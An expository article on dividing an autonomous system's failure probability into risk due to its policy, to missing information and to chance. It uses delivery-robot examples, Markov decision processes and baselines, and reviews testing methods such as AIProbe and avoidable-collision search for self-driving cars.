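# Separating risk caused by a policy from risk built into the environment

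## Failure probability, policies and environments

Part of the risk that an autonomous system such as a driverless car or a delivery robot will fail comes from how it chooses to act. The rest comes from its environment, such as ice, other people's driving or a part that breaks without warning. Two systems can fail equally often but differ in how much of the failure they could have avoided. Suppose two robots each have an accident on one trip in ten, but one takes the worst of several routes while the other has only one route available. The first could reduce its risk by choosing a better route, but the second would need a new road.

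Crash statistics mix the two sources of risk. For *Rise of the machines*, an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports that US operators of highly automated cars must file with the federal road safety agency. They found 64 crashes between 2021 and 2024 that involved a Waymo car with no human driver and that a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police. They judged the Waymo car to be the primary contributor in 5 of these, possibly the primary contributor in another 5, and not the primary contributor in the other 54. The Waymo car was standing still in 28 of the 64. For Cruise, which ended driverless operation in October 2023, the corresponding counts were 6, 3 and 32, out of 41 crashes.

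Waymo's cars may have been able to prevent some of those 54 crashes, even if they contributed little to them. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo cars 40% less often per mile than they ran into the back of human-driven ones in the same areas, so the way a car brakes or positions itself may affect how often others hit it. This evidence is thin, since it rests on 13 crashes and the margin of error just includes no difference. Still, whether a car could have avoided a crash is a separate question from who mainly caused it, and the question of avoidance needs more exact terms.

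### Agents, environments and policies

Most of that vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error which actions lead to good results. Its standard model is the *Markov decision process*. At each step, an agent observes a state (such as its location and remaining battery), picks an action, and moves to the next state. Transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state, given the present state and action. The agent also receives a number, called a reward, at each step. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to include everything from the past that affects what happens next.

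A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action based on what it observes. In the simplest case, it assigns one action to each state. The *environment* is everything outside the agent's choice that affects the outcome, including chance.

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a textbook chapter on the model, defines the environment as everything the agent cannot change arbitrarily, even if the agent knows how it works. By that rule, a robot's motors and sensors are normally part of the environment. According to the chapter, the boundary can be drawn in different places for different purposes. One of its exercises gives several possible choices for a driver's actions: muscle twitches, movements of the steering wheel and pedals, torques on the tyres, or decisions about where to go.

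Anyone dividing risk between a policy and its environment has to decide early where the agent ends and the environment begins. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a car with a faulty perception component that confuses 30 and 80 on speed-limit signs, so the car accelerates to 80 km/h in a 30 km/h zone. If the component counts as part of the environment, the policy responded sensibly to bad information and the environment produced the danger. If it counts as part of the agent, the agent produced the danger, even though the events on the road are the same. The same work points out that this car behaves exactly as an intentionally harmful one would, so the policy alone does not show why the agent acts as it does.

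### Failure probability, baseline and excess risk

*Failure probability* is the chance that a given policy in a given environment leads to a specified bad outcome. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, give an exact version. They mark certain states as error states, where the run ends, and define the risk of a policy π from a starting state x as

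ρ(π, x) = P(the agent enters an error state, given that it starts in x and follows π).

Much other work on risk in reinforcement learning considers the variance of the total reward rather than the probability of failure. In a small grid world, Geibel and Wysotzki found that a policy that heads for the error states as fast as possible has no higher variance than one that heads for the goal as fast as possible. They also keep risk separate from reward. In a chemical plant, for example, the reward is the yield, and they think it inappropriate to include the harm from an explosion in the same number when lives are at stake.

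Geibel and Wysotzki note that an agent cannot in general avoid error states completely, though it should be able to control the risk to some extent. They also note that the policy with the lowest risk is usually not the one people want. Keeping a plant shut down, for example, prevents explosions but produces nothing. They therefore look for the most rewarding policy whose risk stays under a chosen threshold.

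A failure probability of 10% can be judged good or bad only by comparison. The *baseline* is the policy or situation used for this comparison. *Excess risk* is the agent's failure probability minus the baseline's, or F(π) − F(b). It is negative when the agent does better than the baseline. *Unavoidable risk* is the lowest failure probability that any policy in a stated set can reach, so it depends on which policies the set includes.

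### The delivery robot

Suppose a delivery robot is at a depot with a parcel, and failure means an accident on the way. The chance of failure is 10% by bridge, 4% by road, 2% by tunnel, and 0% if the robot leaves the parcel at the depot. The robot takes the bridge, though a careful operator would take the road.

| Baseline | Its failure probability | Excess risk of taking the bridge |
|---|---|---|
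| Tunnel (best delivery route) | 2% | 8 points |
| Road (careful operator) | 4% | 6 points |
| Depot (no delivery) | 0% | 10 points |

Over a thousand trips, the bridge leads to about 100 accidents. Depending on the row, 80, 60 or all 100 of them count as excess, even though the robot, the bridge and the weather are the same in every row.

The careful operator represents competence rather than perfection, and takes a route whose failure probability is 2 points higher than that of the safest route. The unavoidable risk is 2% if the stated set contains only delivery routes and 0% if it also contains staying put. Staying at the depot has a failure probability of zero only because of how the example specifies failure. If failure meant that the parcel does not arrive, leaving it at the depot would fail every time, and the failure probability of the robot on the bridge would be 90 points lower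 than that baseline.

A second robot works in a district where every route fails 10% of the time. Its excess risk relative to the best delivery route is zero, while the robot on the bridge has an excess risk of 8 percentage points. Relative to staying at the depot, both robots have an excess risk of 10 points. Whether the two robots differ in excess risk therefore depends on the baseline.

### Domain risk and policy risk

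The literature on safe reinforcement learning has separate terms for danger that comes from the policy and danger that comes from the environment. In *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023) surveyed 72 papers and proposed common definitions. These start from the possible transitions (a state, an action and the resulting state) and a utility for each.

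- **Domain risk** is a set of bad results, each of which could have turned out better with the same action in the same state. It requires chance, and it leaves the agent's decision-making out of account.
- **Policy risk** is present when a policy can lead to some result that is worse than a result which a different action might have produced from the same state.

Villalobos-Arias and colleagues class a hole in the floor of an otherwise predictable building as an *exploration risk*, a danger in a part of the environment that the agent does not yet know well enough. It is not a domain risk, because an agent that knows where the hole is can always walk round it.

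Domain risk and policy risk can overlap, so they do not divide a failure probability into two parts. An accident on the bridge is a domain risk because the same crossing might have gone well. Taking the bridge is also a policy risk because a trip by road might have gone well. The whole 10% falls under both headings, so subtracting one risk from the total does not give the other.

The formal definition of policy risk is also very easy to satisfy, because it compares single possible outcomes rather than averages. A robot that chooses the tunnel may have an accident there, and a robot on the road may arrive safely, so the tunnel carries policy risk too, even though no delivery route is safer. Leaving the parcel at the depot also carries policy risk if a delivered parcel is worth more than an undelivered one. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues note that policy risks exist in any non-trivial problem,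 which is one of their reasons for leaving them out of their catalogue of 178 "risk factors". Of these factors, 151 have their source in the environment itself, 16 in other actors and 11 in the agent. One can infer little from these proportions about how much failure comes from poor choices, because the catalogue excludes poor choices of action.

The distinction is still useful for labeling two sources of risk: randomness in the environment and the policy's choice of actions that expose it to that randomness. But measuring how much risk comes from each requires a baseline.

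### What would have happened on one trip

Excess risk is a difference between rates. If the robot has ten accidents in a hundred trips over the bridge and would have had about two in the tunnel, the difference does not identify which of the ten accidents the tunnel would have prevented. Identifying them requires knowing the *counterfactual*, or what would have happened in the same case if the agent had acted differently.

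To calculate a counterfactual, researchers use a *structural causal model*, a set of equations that gives each variable as a function of its causes and of unobserved noise. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, show how to write a Markov decision process in this form. The next state becomes a fixed function of the present state, the action and a noise term that carries all the randomness. Researchers then infer which noise values are likely given what actually happened, replace the action with the alternative, and run the equations again with the inferred noise.

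Many structural causal models fit the same decision process but imply different answers to counterfactual questions. Suppose the robot has had an accident on the bridge, and its owner asks whether the road would have been safe that day. If weather causes all the accidents, the robot might fail on the bridge on the worst 10% of days and on the road on the worst 4%. Then, given that it failed on the bridge, it would have failed on the road with probability 4/10, or 40%. If instead wind causes the bridge accidents and traffic causes the road accidents, and the two are independent, the probability is 4%. Both models reproduce the original 10% and 4% exactly, and we cannot tell from a log of past trips which is right if each trip tests only one route.

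Lally and colleagues calculate upper and lower bounds that hold across all the compatible models, and widen them to allow for transition probabilities estimated from limited data. Their method makes two extra assumptions about how outcomes under different actions relate to each other. Without these assumptions, the bounds tend to be too loose to be of much use, and at worst they run from 0 to 1.

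When a failure has several contributors, the usual tool for dividing responsibility among them is the *Shapley value*, which shares a total by averaging what each contributor adds over all the orders in which they could join. Suppose Ann alone can earn 2, Ben alone 4, and the two together 10. Ann adds 2 if she comes first and 6 if she comes second, so her share is 4. Ben adds 4 if he comes first and 8 if he comes second, so his share is 6, and the two shares sum to 10. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) uses the Shapley value to share responsibility for a collision between two vehicles.

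### Five positions on the comparison

Nobody disputes the subtraction, but there are five main positions on which comparison to make. The first is to compare the agent with the best achievable policy. Mu and Najib attribute to the agents only the failure probability above the lowest they could have achieved, which for the robot means 8 points if it has to deliver. The second is to compare the agent with a careful and competent driver, here the operator who takes the road, which gives 6 points. The third is to compare the world with the agent to the world without it, which gives 10 points if the parcel would otherwise have stayed at the depot. The fourth is to look for the causes of one particular failure rather than compare rates. Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, split the result of a single run into the policy's average, the effect of the actions and the effect of chance. On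 their account, a lottery winner picked numbers no better than anyone else's and was lucky in the draw. The fifth is to judge total harm without dividing it by cause. Teoh and colleagues do something similar when they compare Waymo's 1.28 crashes per million miles with 4.06 for human drivers, counting every crash regardless of who caused it.

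## Comparing the agent with the best achievable policy

One natural baseline is the lowest failure probability that any available policy could have achieved. An agent should not be held responsible for risk up to that level, because no available policy could have reduced it further. Any risk above that level results from the choice of policy, since at least one available policy would have avoided it. Philosophers call the underlying idea the principle of alternative possibilities, under which people are responsible for a harm only if they could have prevented it.

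The baseline does not depend on how well people drive or what a court thinks is reasonable, so it works for tasks that no human has ever done. The excess risk cannot be negative if the agent's own policy is in the set of policies considered. An engineer can also see from the result whether to improve the agent or its surroundings.

### Attributable value

Mu and Najib give this position an exact form. They model several agents that act at the same time, and what they call a strategy is a policy. For a bad outcome φ, such as a crash within a set number of steps, they define the *attributable value* of the agents' joint strategy σ as

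attributable value = P(φ under σ) − the lowest P(φ under σ′) over all joint strategies σ′.

Their simplest example is a car at a T-junction. If it turns left it will certainly be late, and if it turns right it will be late with probability 0.2. For a car that turns left, the attributable value is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A car that chose by tossing a coin would be late with probability 0.6, so its attributable value would be 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. A car that turns right has an attributable value of zero, even when it arrives late.

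In another of their examples, two cars approach a junction in snow. If neither brakes, they crash. If both brake, one fails to stop with probability 0.2 and the other with probability 0.6, and they crash only if both fail, so the probability of a crash is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. No joint strategy has a lower crash probability. The attributable value is therefore 0 if both cars brake, even if they collide, and 1 − 0.12 = 0.88 if neither brakes. The definition gives only this total, which Mu and Najib then divide between the cars. Other methods divide an agent's excess risk among its successive decisions.

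Here "best" means safest, but it could be defined differently. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) uses the same kind of subtraction but measures expected return, which can include speed and cost as well as safety. It defines *inefficiency* as the expected return of the optimal joint policy minus that of the actual one. The two measures can give different results for the delivery robot. Suppose an accident costs $100 and taking the bridge instead of the tunnel saves time worth $10. The bridge adds $8 to the expected cost of accidents, so it is still better overall by $2. If no other route is better, a robot that takes the bridge has zero inefficiency, but 8 percentage points of its accident risk are still attributable to it.

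### Calculating the lowest failure probability

With three routes and one decision, we can find the lowest failure probability by comparing three numbers. Longer tasks have too many policies to check individually. With three actions in each of 100 states, there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ ways to assign one action to each state. The standard methods instead compute the lowest failure probability state by state.

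To see how, suppose the delivery robot's tunnel is now often closed, so an attempt to use it may end with the robot back at the depot, free to choose again. The model has three states: depot, delivered and accident.

| Action at the depot | Accident | Delivered | Back at the depot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 10% | 90% | – |
| Road | 4% | 96% | – |
| Tunnel | 1% | 49% | 50% |

Let x be the lowest probability of an accident, starting from the depot. The accident state has the value 1 and the delivered state has the value 0. The value of any other state is the average value of the states that might come next, under whichever action makes that average smallest. This rule is a *Bellman equation*, and for the depot it reads

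x = min(0.10, 0.04, 0.01 + 0.5x).

The unknown x appears on both sides because the tunnel can send the robot back to where it started. *Value iteration* solves the equation by repeated substitution:

1. Start with x = 0. The right-hand side is min(0.10, 0.04, 0.01) = 0.01.
2. Put 0.01 in for x. The tunnel now gives 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.015, which is still the smallest.
3. Put in 0.015 to get 0.0175, then 0.01875, and so on towards 0.02.

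After n rounds, the number is the lowest achievable probability of an accident within n departures. Its limit, 2%, is the tunnel's failure probability in the original example, so the bridge's excess risk is again 10 − 2 = 8 percentage points.

*Linear programming* gives the same answer by finding the largest x that satisfies x ≤ 0.10, x ≤ 0.04 and x ≤ 0.01 + 0.5x. The last condition simplifies to x ≤ 0.02, so the answer is 0.02. Maximizing x finds the minimum because each inequality keeps x from exceeding the value of one action, so the largest x that satisfies them all is the value of the best action. A bigger model has one variable for each state and one inequality for each action in each state.

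According to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024), linear programming gives exact answers but often performs worse than other methods once a system has more than a few thousand states. The most prominent alternative is value iteration, which approaches the answer from below. Until about a decade ago, the version in popular tools had no sound rule for when to stop. Stopping too soon underestimates the unavoidable risk and overstates how much the agent adds to it. If value iteration stopped after three rounds, the robot's excess risk would come out at 8.25 points.

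*Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a remedy called interval iteration, which runs a second sequence downwards from 1. For the robot, this sequence goes 4%, 3%, 2.5%, so after three rounds the unavoidable risk must lie between 1.75% and 2.5%. The calculation can stop once the gap between the two bounds is small enough.

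Chatterjee and colleagues mainly aim to let outsiders check such results without trusting the software that produced them. To check that the robot's unavoidable risk is at most 3%, an outsider puts 0.03 into the right-hand side of the equation and gets 0.025. Because the result is no larger than the input, the 3% limit holds. This could matter in a dispute, since the company that built an agent may also calculate how much of its risk was unavoidable.

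If the robot may also wait at the depot for as long as it likes, the equation becomes x = min(0.10, 0.04, 0.01 + 0.5x, x), because waiting leaves the robot where it was. Every number from 0 to 0.02 solves this equation. Chatterjee and colleagues explain that the correct answer is always the smallest solution. Here that is 0, because a robot that waits forever never has an accident. The sequence that starts from 1 would still converge to 2%, and the linear program would also give 2%. To prevent this error, the software first has to find every state from which the agent can avoid failure with certainty and set the value of each to zero.

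### States from which no policy is safe

Finding those states is simpler than calculating probabilities, and an agent can do it without knowing the probabilities. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) uses a damage signal D, which is 1 when something unsafe happens and 0 otherwise. Each step is scored as log(1 − D), which is 0 for a safe step and −∞ for an unsafe one. The *barrier function* B*(s, a) is the best expected total score that any policy can achieve after taking action a in state s.

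B*(s, a) has only two values. It is 0 if some policy guarantees that no damage will follow, and −∞ if every policy leaves some chance of damage, because even a tiny probability multiplied by −∞ is −∞. When every action in a state has the value −∞, no policy is safe from there. The function has its own Bellman equation, which carries the −∞ backwards, so an action is unsafe if it can cause damage at once or lead to a state where every action is unsafe.

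At the depot, the bridge, road and tunnel all score −∞, while waiting forever scores 0. The barrier function therefore shows whether the agent could have ruled out failure, but it gives the same score to a route with a 10% chance of failure and one with a one-in-a-billion chance. This makes it better suited to an absolute prohibition than to dividing risk between the policy and the environment.

Castellano and colleagues prove that an agent can find all the unsafe actions in a finite expected number of trials, though it has to suffer some damage to do so. Their bound on the number of trials is inversely proportional to the smallest nonzero transition probability in the environment. They also treat a looser requirement, which permits a fixed amount of damage in each run, by adding the remaining allowance to the state.

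The method was tested on a simulated robot that moves at constant speed around a square with an obstacle in the middle. The robot cannot turn instantly, so if it gets too close to a wall while facing it, it will crash however it steers, even though an earlier turn would have prevented the collision. Whether a collision counts as avoidable therefore depends on the point in the run from which it is judged. After 20,000 training episodes, an ordinary learning agent reached its goal safely in 49 of 100 runs. An agent that had first learned the barrier, and kept to the actions it allowed, did so in all 100. Judged from the start of the run, most if not all of the ordinary agent's 51 failures were therefore excess, meaning that a better policy would have avoided them.

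### What the best policy is allowed to know

So far, the best policy has had full access to the current state. Now suppose a robot must go through one of two doors without being able to see what is behind them. A hazard is behind one of the doors, with equal probability for each. A policy that could see through doors would never fail, while any policy that can't would fail 50% of the time. The robot's excess risk is therefore 50 percentage points when compared with the policy that sees through doors, and zero when compared with the best policy that can't.

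One response is to use both baselines. Meng, Austin and Achim (2026), in *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability*, do this for expected costs in general, and counting each failure as a cost of 1 gives the version for failure probabilities. Write F(π) for the failure probability of the actual policy and define two minimums:

- **F_full** is the failure probability of a policy that knows the hidden state and picks the best action for it.
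- **F_obs** is the lowest failure probability of any policy that has only the agent's observations.

A fully informed policy can always copy one that knows less, so F_full is never higher than F_obs. The actual policy has only its observations to go on, so F_obs is never higher than F(π). Adding and subtracting the same terms gives

F(π) = [F(π) − F_obs] + [F_obs − F_full] + F_full.

The three parts are the risk due to choice, the risk due to missing information, and the risk due to chance. None of them can be negative.

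For the plain two doors, the parts are 0, 50 and 0 points. In a richer case, all three are nonzero. Suppose the hazard makes a faint noise, and the robot's microphone places it behind the correct door 80% of the time. Also, the floor behind the safe door is slippery and causes an accident 10% of the time. The robot ignores the noise and always goes left, so it fails with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 55%. A policy that avoids the noise would fail with probability 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 28%. A policy that sees through doors would fail 10% of the time.

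| Source of risk | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | 55 − 28 | 27 |
| Missing information | 28 − 10 | 18 |
| Chance | 10 | 10 |

More training can remove the 27 points. Removing the 18 points requires a better microphone or a camera, and removing the remaining 10 requires a new floor.

Meng and colleagues prove that missing information adds no risk exactly when a single action is best in every hidden state that the observations leave open. When the best action differs between two hidden states, the added risk depends on how likely each state is and how much the wrong action raises the risk there. If the hazard is behind the left door 90% of the time, a robot that always goes right fails only 10% of the time, so missing information adds 10 percentage points of risk, compared with 50 when the hazard is equally likely to be behind either door.

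The split between missing information and chance is less firm than the equation suggests, because it depends on what the modeler puts into the hidden state. For example, the tunnel's 2% risk could fall on either side if the day's conditions determine, before the robot leaves, which routes would end in an accident. If the causes on the three routes are independent, a policy with access to all of them would fail only on days when every route was bad. The probability of such a day is 0.10 × 0.04 × 0.02, or one in 12,500, so nearly all of the 2% is missing information. If bad weather causes every accident and the tunnel fails only on days when the bridge and road would fail too, a policy that used the weather could do no better than always taking the tunnel, so the whole 2% counts as chance. The 8 points attributed to the robot's choice are the same in both cases.

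F_obs looks like the fairer baseline for holding an agent to account. *Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (2018) argues that an agent is to blame for a harm only if it knew how to prevent it. Knowing that a way existed is not enough. The robot at the doors knows that one is safe but not which, so under this rule it is not to blame. The paper classes blame without such knowledge as strict liability, meaning liability for a guilty act without a guilty mind.

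The comparison can also depend on either what the agent knew or what it believed. In *Responsibility and blame*, the degree of blame depends on the agent's beliefs before it acted. A marksman who is wrongly certain that he does not have the live bullet can be fully responsible for a death and bear no blame for it. This rule would also excuse a robot that was certain, without evidence, that the left door was safe. F_obs depends instead on what the observations support, so a robot that hears the noise and ignores it has 27 points of excess risk whatever it believes.

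Learned policies often fail in this way. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) describe a simulated mouse that searches mazes for cheese. In training the cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so the mouse may learn to run there wherever the cheese is. They measure the mouse's shortfall against the best policy for each maze. If the mouse can see the whole maze, its policy causes the entire shortfall. If it can see only part of the maze, they allow for the smallest shortfall that any one policy could achieve.

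The comparison is harder when the agent can forget. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) considers repairing a definition of responsibility by requiring that the agent knew of a strategy that would have worked. This seems to work for agents that remember everything, but it gives the wrong verdict in a case where a single agent loses track of what it knew earlier. A robot that hears the noise and deletes the recording before it reaches the doors has the same problem. If both floors are dry, it can do no better than 50% when it chooses, even though it once had the information to do better.

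Another objection is that using F_obs rewards manufacturers for removing sensors. Removing the microphone moves 27 points from choice to missing information without making anyone safer. The three-way split partly answers this, since the 27 points still appear in the missing-information term and someone can ask the manufacturer about them. If the robot could have switched on a sensor and did not, the loss belongs under choice, because switching it on was an available action.

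### Which policies are permitted

The minimum also depends on which policies are in the set. Letting the delivery robot refuse the job lowers its unavoidable risk from 2% to 0%. If it has to deliver and the city closes the tunnel to robots, the unavoidable risk rises to 4% and the excess risk falls from 8 percentage points to 6. Whoever defines the set can therefore make a bad policy look better by leaving out safer ones.

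Defenders of the position can reply that someone imposed each restriction, and that comparing the minimum failure probability before and after a restriction shows how much risk it added. Of the 10% failure probability on the bridge, 2 percentage points come from the decision to have the parcel delivered, 2 from the closure of the tunnel, and 6 from the robot's choice of the bridge over the road. This is a good reply when the restrictions were imposed deliberately and in a known order. It does not settle whether a robot should refuse a dangerous delivery, which depends on what happens if the parcel is not delivered.

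Time limits also restrict the set of achievable policies, though less visibly. *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues) describes a system that can attempt a task in two ways. The safe procedure succeeds with probability 0.3 and otherwise lets the system start again. The risky procedure succeeds with probability 0.5 and otherwise fails completely. With no deadline, the system can repeat the safe procedure until it works, so its unavoidable risk is zero. If missing a deadline also counts as failure and there is time for only one attempt, the risky procedure is best and the minimum risk is 50%. With time for two attempts, the best plan is to try the safe procedure first and the risky one if that fails, which lowers the minimum risk to 0.7 × 0.5 = 35%.

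That plan requires the system to track which attempt it is on. Mu and Najib consider only *memoryless* strategies, in which the probability of each action depends only on the current state. If the state does not record the number of attempts, the best memoryless strategy chooses randomly between the two procedures and fails about 46% of the time. A system that always takes the risky procedure fails 50% of the time, so its excess risk is about 4 points compared with the best memoryless strategy and 15 points compared with the best strategy with memory. Mu and Najib acknowledge that outcomes with time limits may require memory and leave that extension to future work. In a small model, the problem can be solved by adding the attempt number to the state, much as Castellano and colleagues add the remaining damage allowance.

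### When the model of the environment is wrong

Every minimum above is calculated from a model, so an error in the model can shift risk between the unavoidable part and the robot's excess. If the model wrongly gives the tunnel a failure probability of 6%, the road appears to be the best route, the estimated unavoidable risk rises from 2% to 4%, and the robot's estimated excess risk falls from 8 points to 6. Leaving the tunnel out of the model has the same effect. A developer that supplies its own model benefits from either mistake, because both make the robot's policy look better.

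Unbiased errors in the risk estimates tend to make the best achievable policy look safer than it is, because picking the lowest of several noisy estimates favors those that are too low. Suppose two routes each fail 4% of the time, and each estimate is equally likely to be 3% or 5%, independently of the other. The lower estimate is 3% in three cases out of four, so it averages 3.5%. The comparison then attributes the other 0.5 percentage points to the agent, although that risk is built into the environment.

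One reply is to report a range. If the tunnel is known only to fail between 1% and 5% of the time, then the unavoidable risk is between 1% and 4%, because the robot can always take the road, where the risk is 4%. The robot's excess risk is then between 6 and 9 percentage points. Software can compute such ranges, but Forejt and colleagues explain that modelers often represent unknown parts of an environment as open choices, in the same way as a controller's decisions. Minimizing over all the open choices treats the unknown parts as behaving as helpfully as possible, and gives 1%. Getting the 4% requires minimizing over the robot's choices under the worst case for the tunnel.

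Another reply is to find a policy that succeeds, without using the model. If some other robot makes the same trip a hundred times without an accident, the unavoidable risk is below about 3%, with 95% confidence. AIProbe, a method for testing autonomous agents, also looks for a policy that succeeds. Finding one can show that a failure was avoidable, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the failure was unavoidable, because the search may have missed a policy that works.

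## Testing whether any agent could have succeeded

Calculating the lowest achievable failure probability requires a model of the environment small enough to solve. People who test robots, cars or software agents rarely have one, but they can instead take each failure separately and look for a plan or policy that succeeds in the same situation.

A warehouse robot may keep failing to carry packages to a storage area because its model leaves out the slippery tiles on the floor, or because a new pallet blocks every path. Better training could solve the first problem, but no robot can succeed in the second case until someone moves the pallet. Mehta, Anand and colleagues (2025), of Oregon State University, give this example in *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing*, and they built a tool called AIProbe to tell the two situations apart.

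### How AIProbe works

AIProbe needs a simulator and a way to watch the agent act, but no access to the agent's internals. It works in four steps:

1. It generates varied environments and tasks. To do so, it divides the range of each adjustable feature into equal intervals and samples from every interval. In Lava, a grid world where the agent has to reach a goal without stepping into lava, the features include the size of the grid, the number and position of the lava tiles, and the start and goal.
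2. A separate planner searches for a safe sequence of actions from start to goal. It has the same actions as the agent but does not use the agent's model. It estimates how many actions the goal is away, tries random sequences of that length in the simulator, and continues from wherever they end. If a sequence ends in an unsafe state, the planner backs up and tries another.
3. The agent attempts the tasks that the planner solved.
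4. AIProbe compares the two. If the planner succeeded and the agent failed, it records an agent error. If the planner found no safe plan, it records an environment error.

Mehta and colleagues used five simulated domains, with 10,000 combinations of environment and task for each random seed and up to 1.5 hours of search per combination. In each domain they tested a base agent and three deliberately damaged versions of it. One lacked part of the information about its state, one had a faulty reward, and one had both defects. These are the averages over ten seeds:

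| Domain | Planner succeeded | Judged infeasible | Errors by base agent | Errors by damaged agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava | 3,185 | 6,815 | 0 | 2,138 each |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft avoiding a collision) | 9,975 | 25 | 263 | 96 to 125 |
| Cooperative Navigation (three agents, three landmarks) | 9,939 | 48 | 98 | 3,373 to 8,998 |
| Flappy Bird (a video game) | 1,375 | 933 | 268 | 675 to 833 |

In Lava, the base agent fails 68% of all tasks but none of the feasible ones. A damaged agent fails 90% of all tasks and 67% of the feasible ones. Without the planner to identify which tasks are feasible, both agents would seem to perform poorly.

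The 68% does not estimate unavoidable risk in any real place, because that risk depends on how often each layout occurs there. AIProbe instead draws the number of lava tiles uniformly from zero up to enough to cover the whole grid, so many of its grids are mostly lava.

### Two oddities in the aircraft results

The ACAS Xu figures are less consistent. Adding 263 agent errors to 25 infeasible tasks gives 288 failures for the base agent. But Mehta and colleagues report about 54 failures for the same agent when they compare AIProbe with other testing tools, and 483 when they compare it with tasks written by a language model. Duplicate failures do not account for the gap, since the figure of 54 is the same with and without them, and the paper does not explain it. If 25 tasks are infeasible in each case, the agent is responsible for 53%, 91% or 95% of the failures, from the lowest count to the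 highest. That makes it the larger source of failure in all three cases, though only narrowly in the first.

The damaged agents also made fewer errors than the base agent. Leaving out the distance to the other aircraft, for example, cut the errors from 263 to 120. Mehta and colleagues report from the logs that the damaged agents flew faster and covered more distance, which kept them clear of collisions. A worse model of the world can therefore produce a safer policy, so counting failures does not measure how good an agent's model is.

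This result is also evidence, independent of the planner, that some of the base agent's collisions were avoidable. All the agents faced the same feasible tasks. The agent with both defects failed only 96 of them, so it passed at least 167 of the 263 that the base agent failed. In those tasks, a working policy with less information than the base agent avoided the collision.

### What the search can and cannot establish

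AIProbe's planner tries a limited number of random action sequences, so it can miss a plan that exists. Mehta and colleagues compared it with breadth-first search, which tries every sequence of one action, then every sequence of two, and so on. In Lava, both methods found the same number of infeasible tasks, 6,938 in that run. In ACAS Xu, AIProbe's planner labeled 22 tasks infeasible, while breadth-first search showed only 3 to be infeasible and ran out of time on another 22. In Flappy Bird, the planner's count of infeasible tasks was 817 and breadth-first search's was 20. In Cooperative Navigation, the counts were 34 and 0.

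Outside Lava, "infeasible" mostly means that nobody has found a plan yet. About 7,700 Flappy Bird tasks have no verdict because the search timed out. A planner that stops searching too early makes the agent look better, because it attributes some of the agent's risk to the environment.

AIProbe's search can succeed where an agent would have to guess, because its planner works by trial and error in the simulator and can undo a fatal step. An agent at the two doors cannot undo one, yet AIProbe would classify that task as feasible and attribute every wrong guess to the agent. In effect, the baseline is F_full (full knowledge of the hidden state) rather than F_obs (only the agent's observations).

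AIProbe's classification hides a difference between two of the damaged Lava agents. One has no information about where the lava is, while the other has the information but no penalty for stepping in. Both made 2,138 errors, all of which AIProbe classes as agent errors. Under the three-way split, many of the first agent's failures would come from missing information, while the second agent's would come from choice. Mehta and colleagues chose not to locate the defect within the agent, and a developer has to fix both agents anyway. But the distinction matters for deciding whether the agent chose badly.

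*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) studies agents that have to decide whether to check a stored memory before relying on it. A correct memory and an outdated one can look identical until the agent checks, so any policy has to act the same way in both cases. The paper therefore compares the agent with a planner that has only the agent's own information. But the planner relies on estimated beliefs and reliabilities, so its answer is exact only if those estimates are right.

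AIProbe also assumes that an action in a given state always has the same result, so it classifies each task as solvable or unsolvable rather than giving a probability. In the fifth domain, Bipedal Walker, a two-legged robot crosses rough ground in a physics engine with slight randomness. The base agent failed about 7,880 of the 10,000 tasks, and AIProbe could not attribute any of these failures to the agent or the environment.

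One way round this is to fix the simulator's random numbers in advance, as Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) do in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*. But this gives a planner even more hindsight. If AIProbe tested the delivery robot this way, and accidents on the three routes had independent causes, the planner could almost always find a route that had no accident in that run. Nearly all of the bridge's 10 percentage points of risk would then count as avoidable, although always taking the tunnel would avoid only 8. To measure those 8 points, a tester would have to run each route many times with fresh random numbers and compare the failure rates.

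### Searching for a better policy instead of a plan

In *Generating Avoidable Collision Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Calò, Arcaini and colleagues use a narrower set of alternatives. They call a self-driving car's collision avoidable if the same car, with its path planner configured differently, would not have crashed in the same scenario. The configuration is a set of weights that determine how heavily the planner penalizes things like hard acceleration or a dangerous path. They search either for a collision first and then for a configuration that prevents it, or for both together. The combined search found more avoidable collisions, because the two-step search may settle on crashes so severe that no configuration would prevent them.

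This test uses an alternative policy that the car could run, so it is less prone to hindsight than a test that uses a planner that can undo its mistakes. But the configuration is still chosen after the scenario is known. Weights that favor hard braking might prevent one crash and cause another. Both crashes would then count as avoidable, even if no single configuration avoids both, so the share of avoidable crashes can be larger than the excess risk relative to the best configuration.

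In *Safety Reference Benchmarks with Avoidability Criteria for Evaluating Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tran, Riviere and colleagues object that the definition misses failures that changing the weights cannot fix, such as faulty perception or a flaw in the planner's logic. It would class the resulting collisions as unavoidable, even though a better car would have prevented them. The definition is also tied to one planner design, so it is hard to use for comparing cars. Tran and colleagues instead use a simulated careful driver to judge whether a collision was avoidable.

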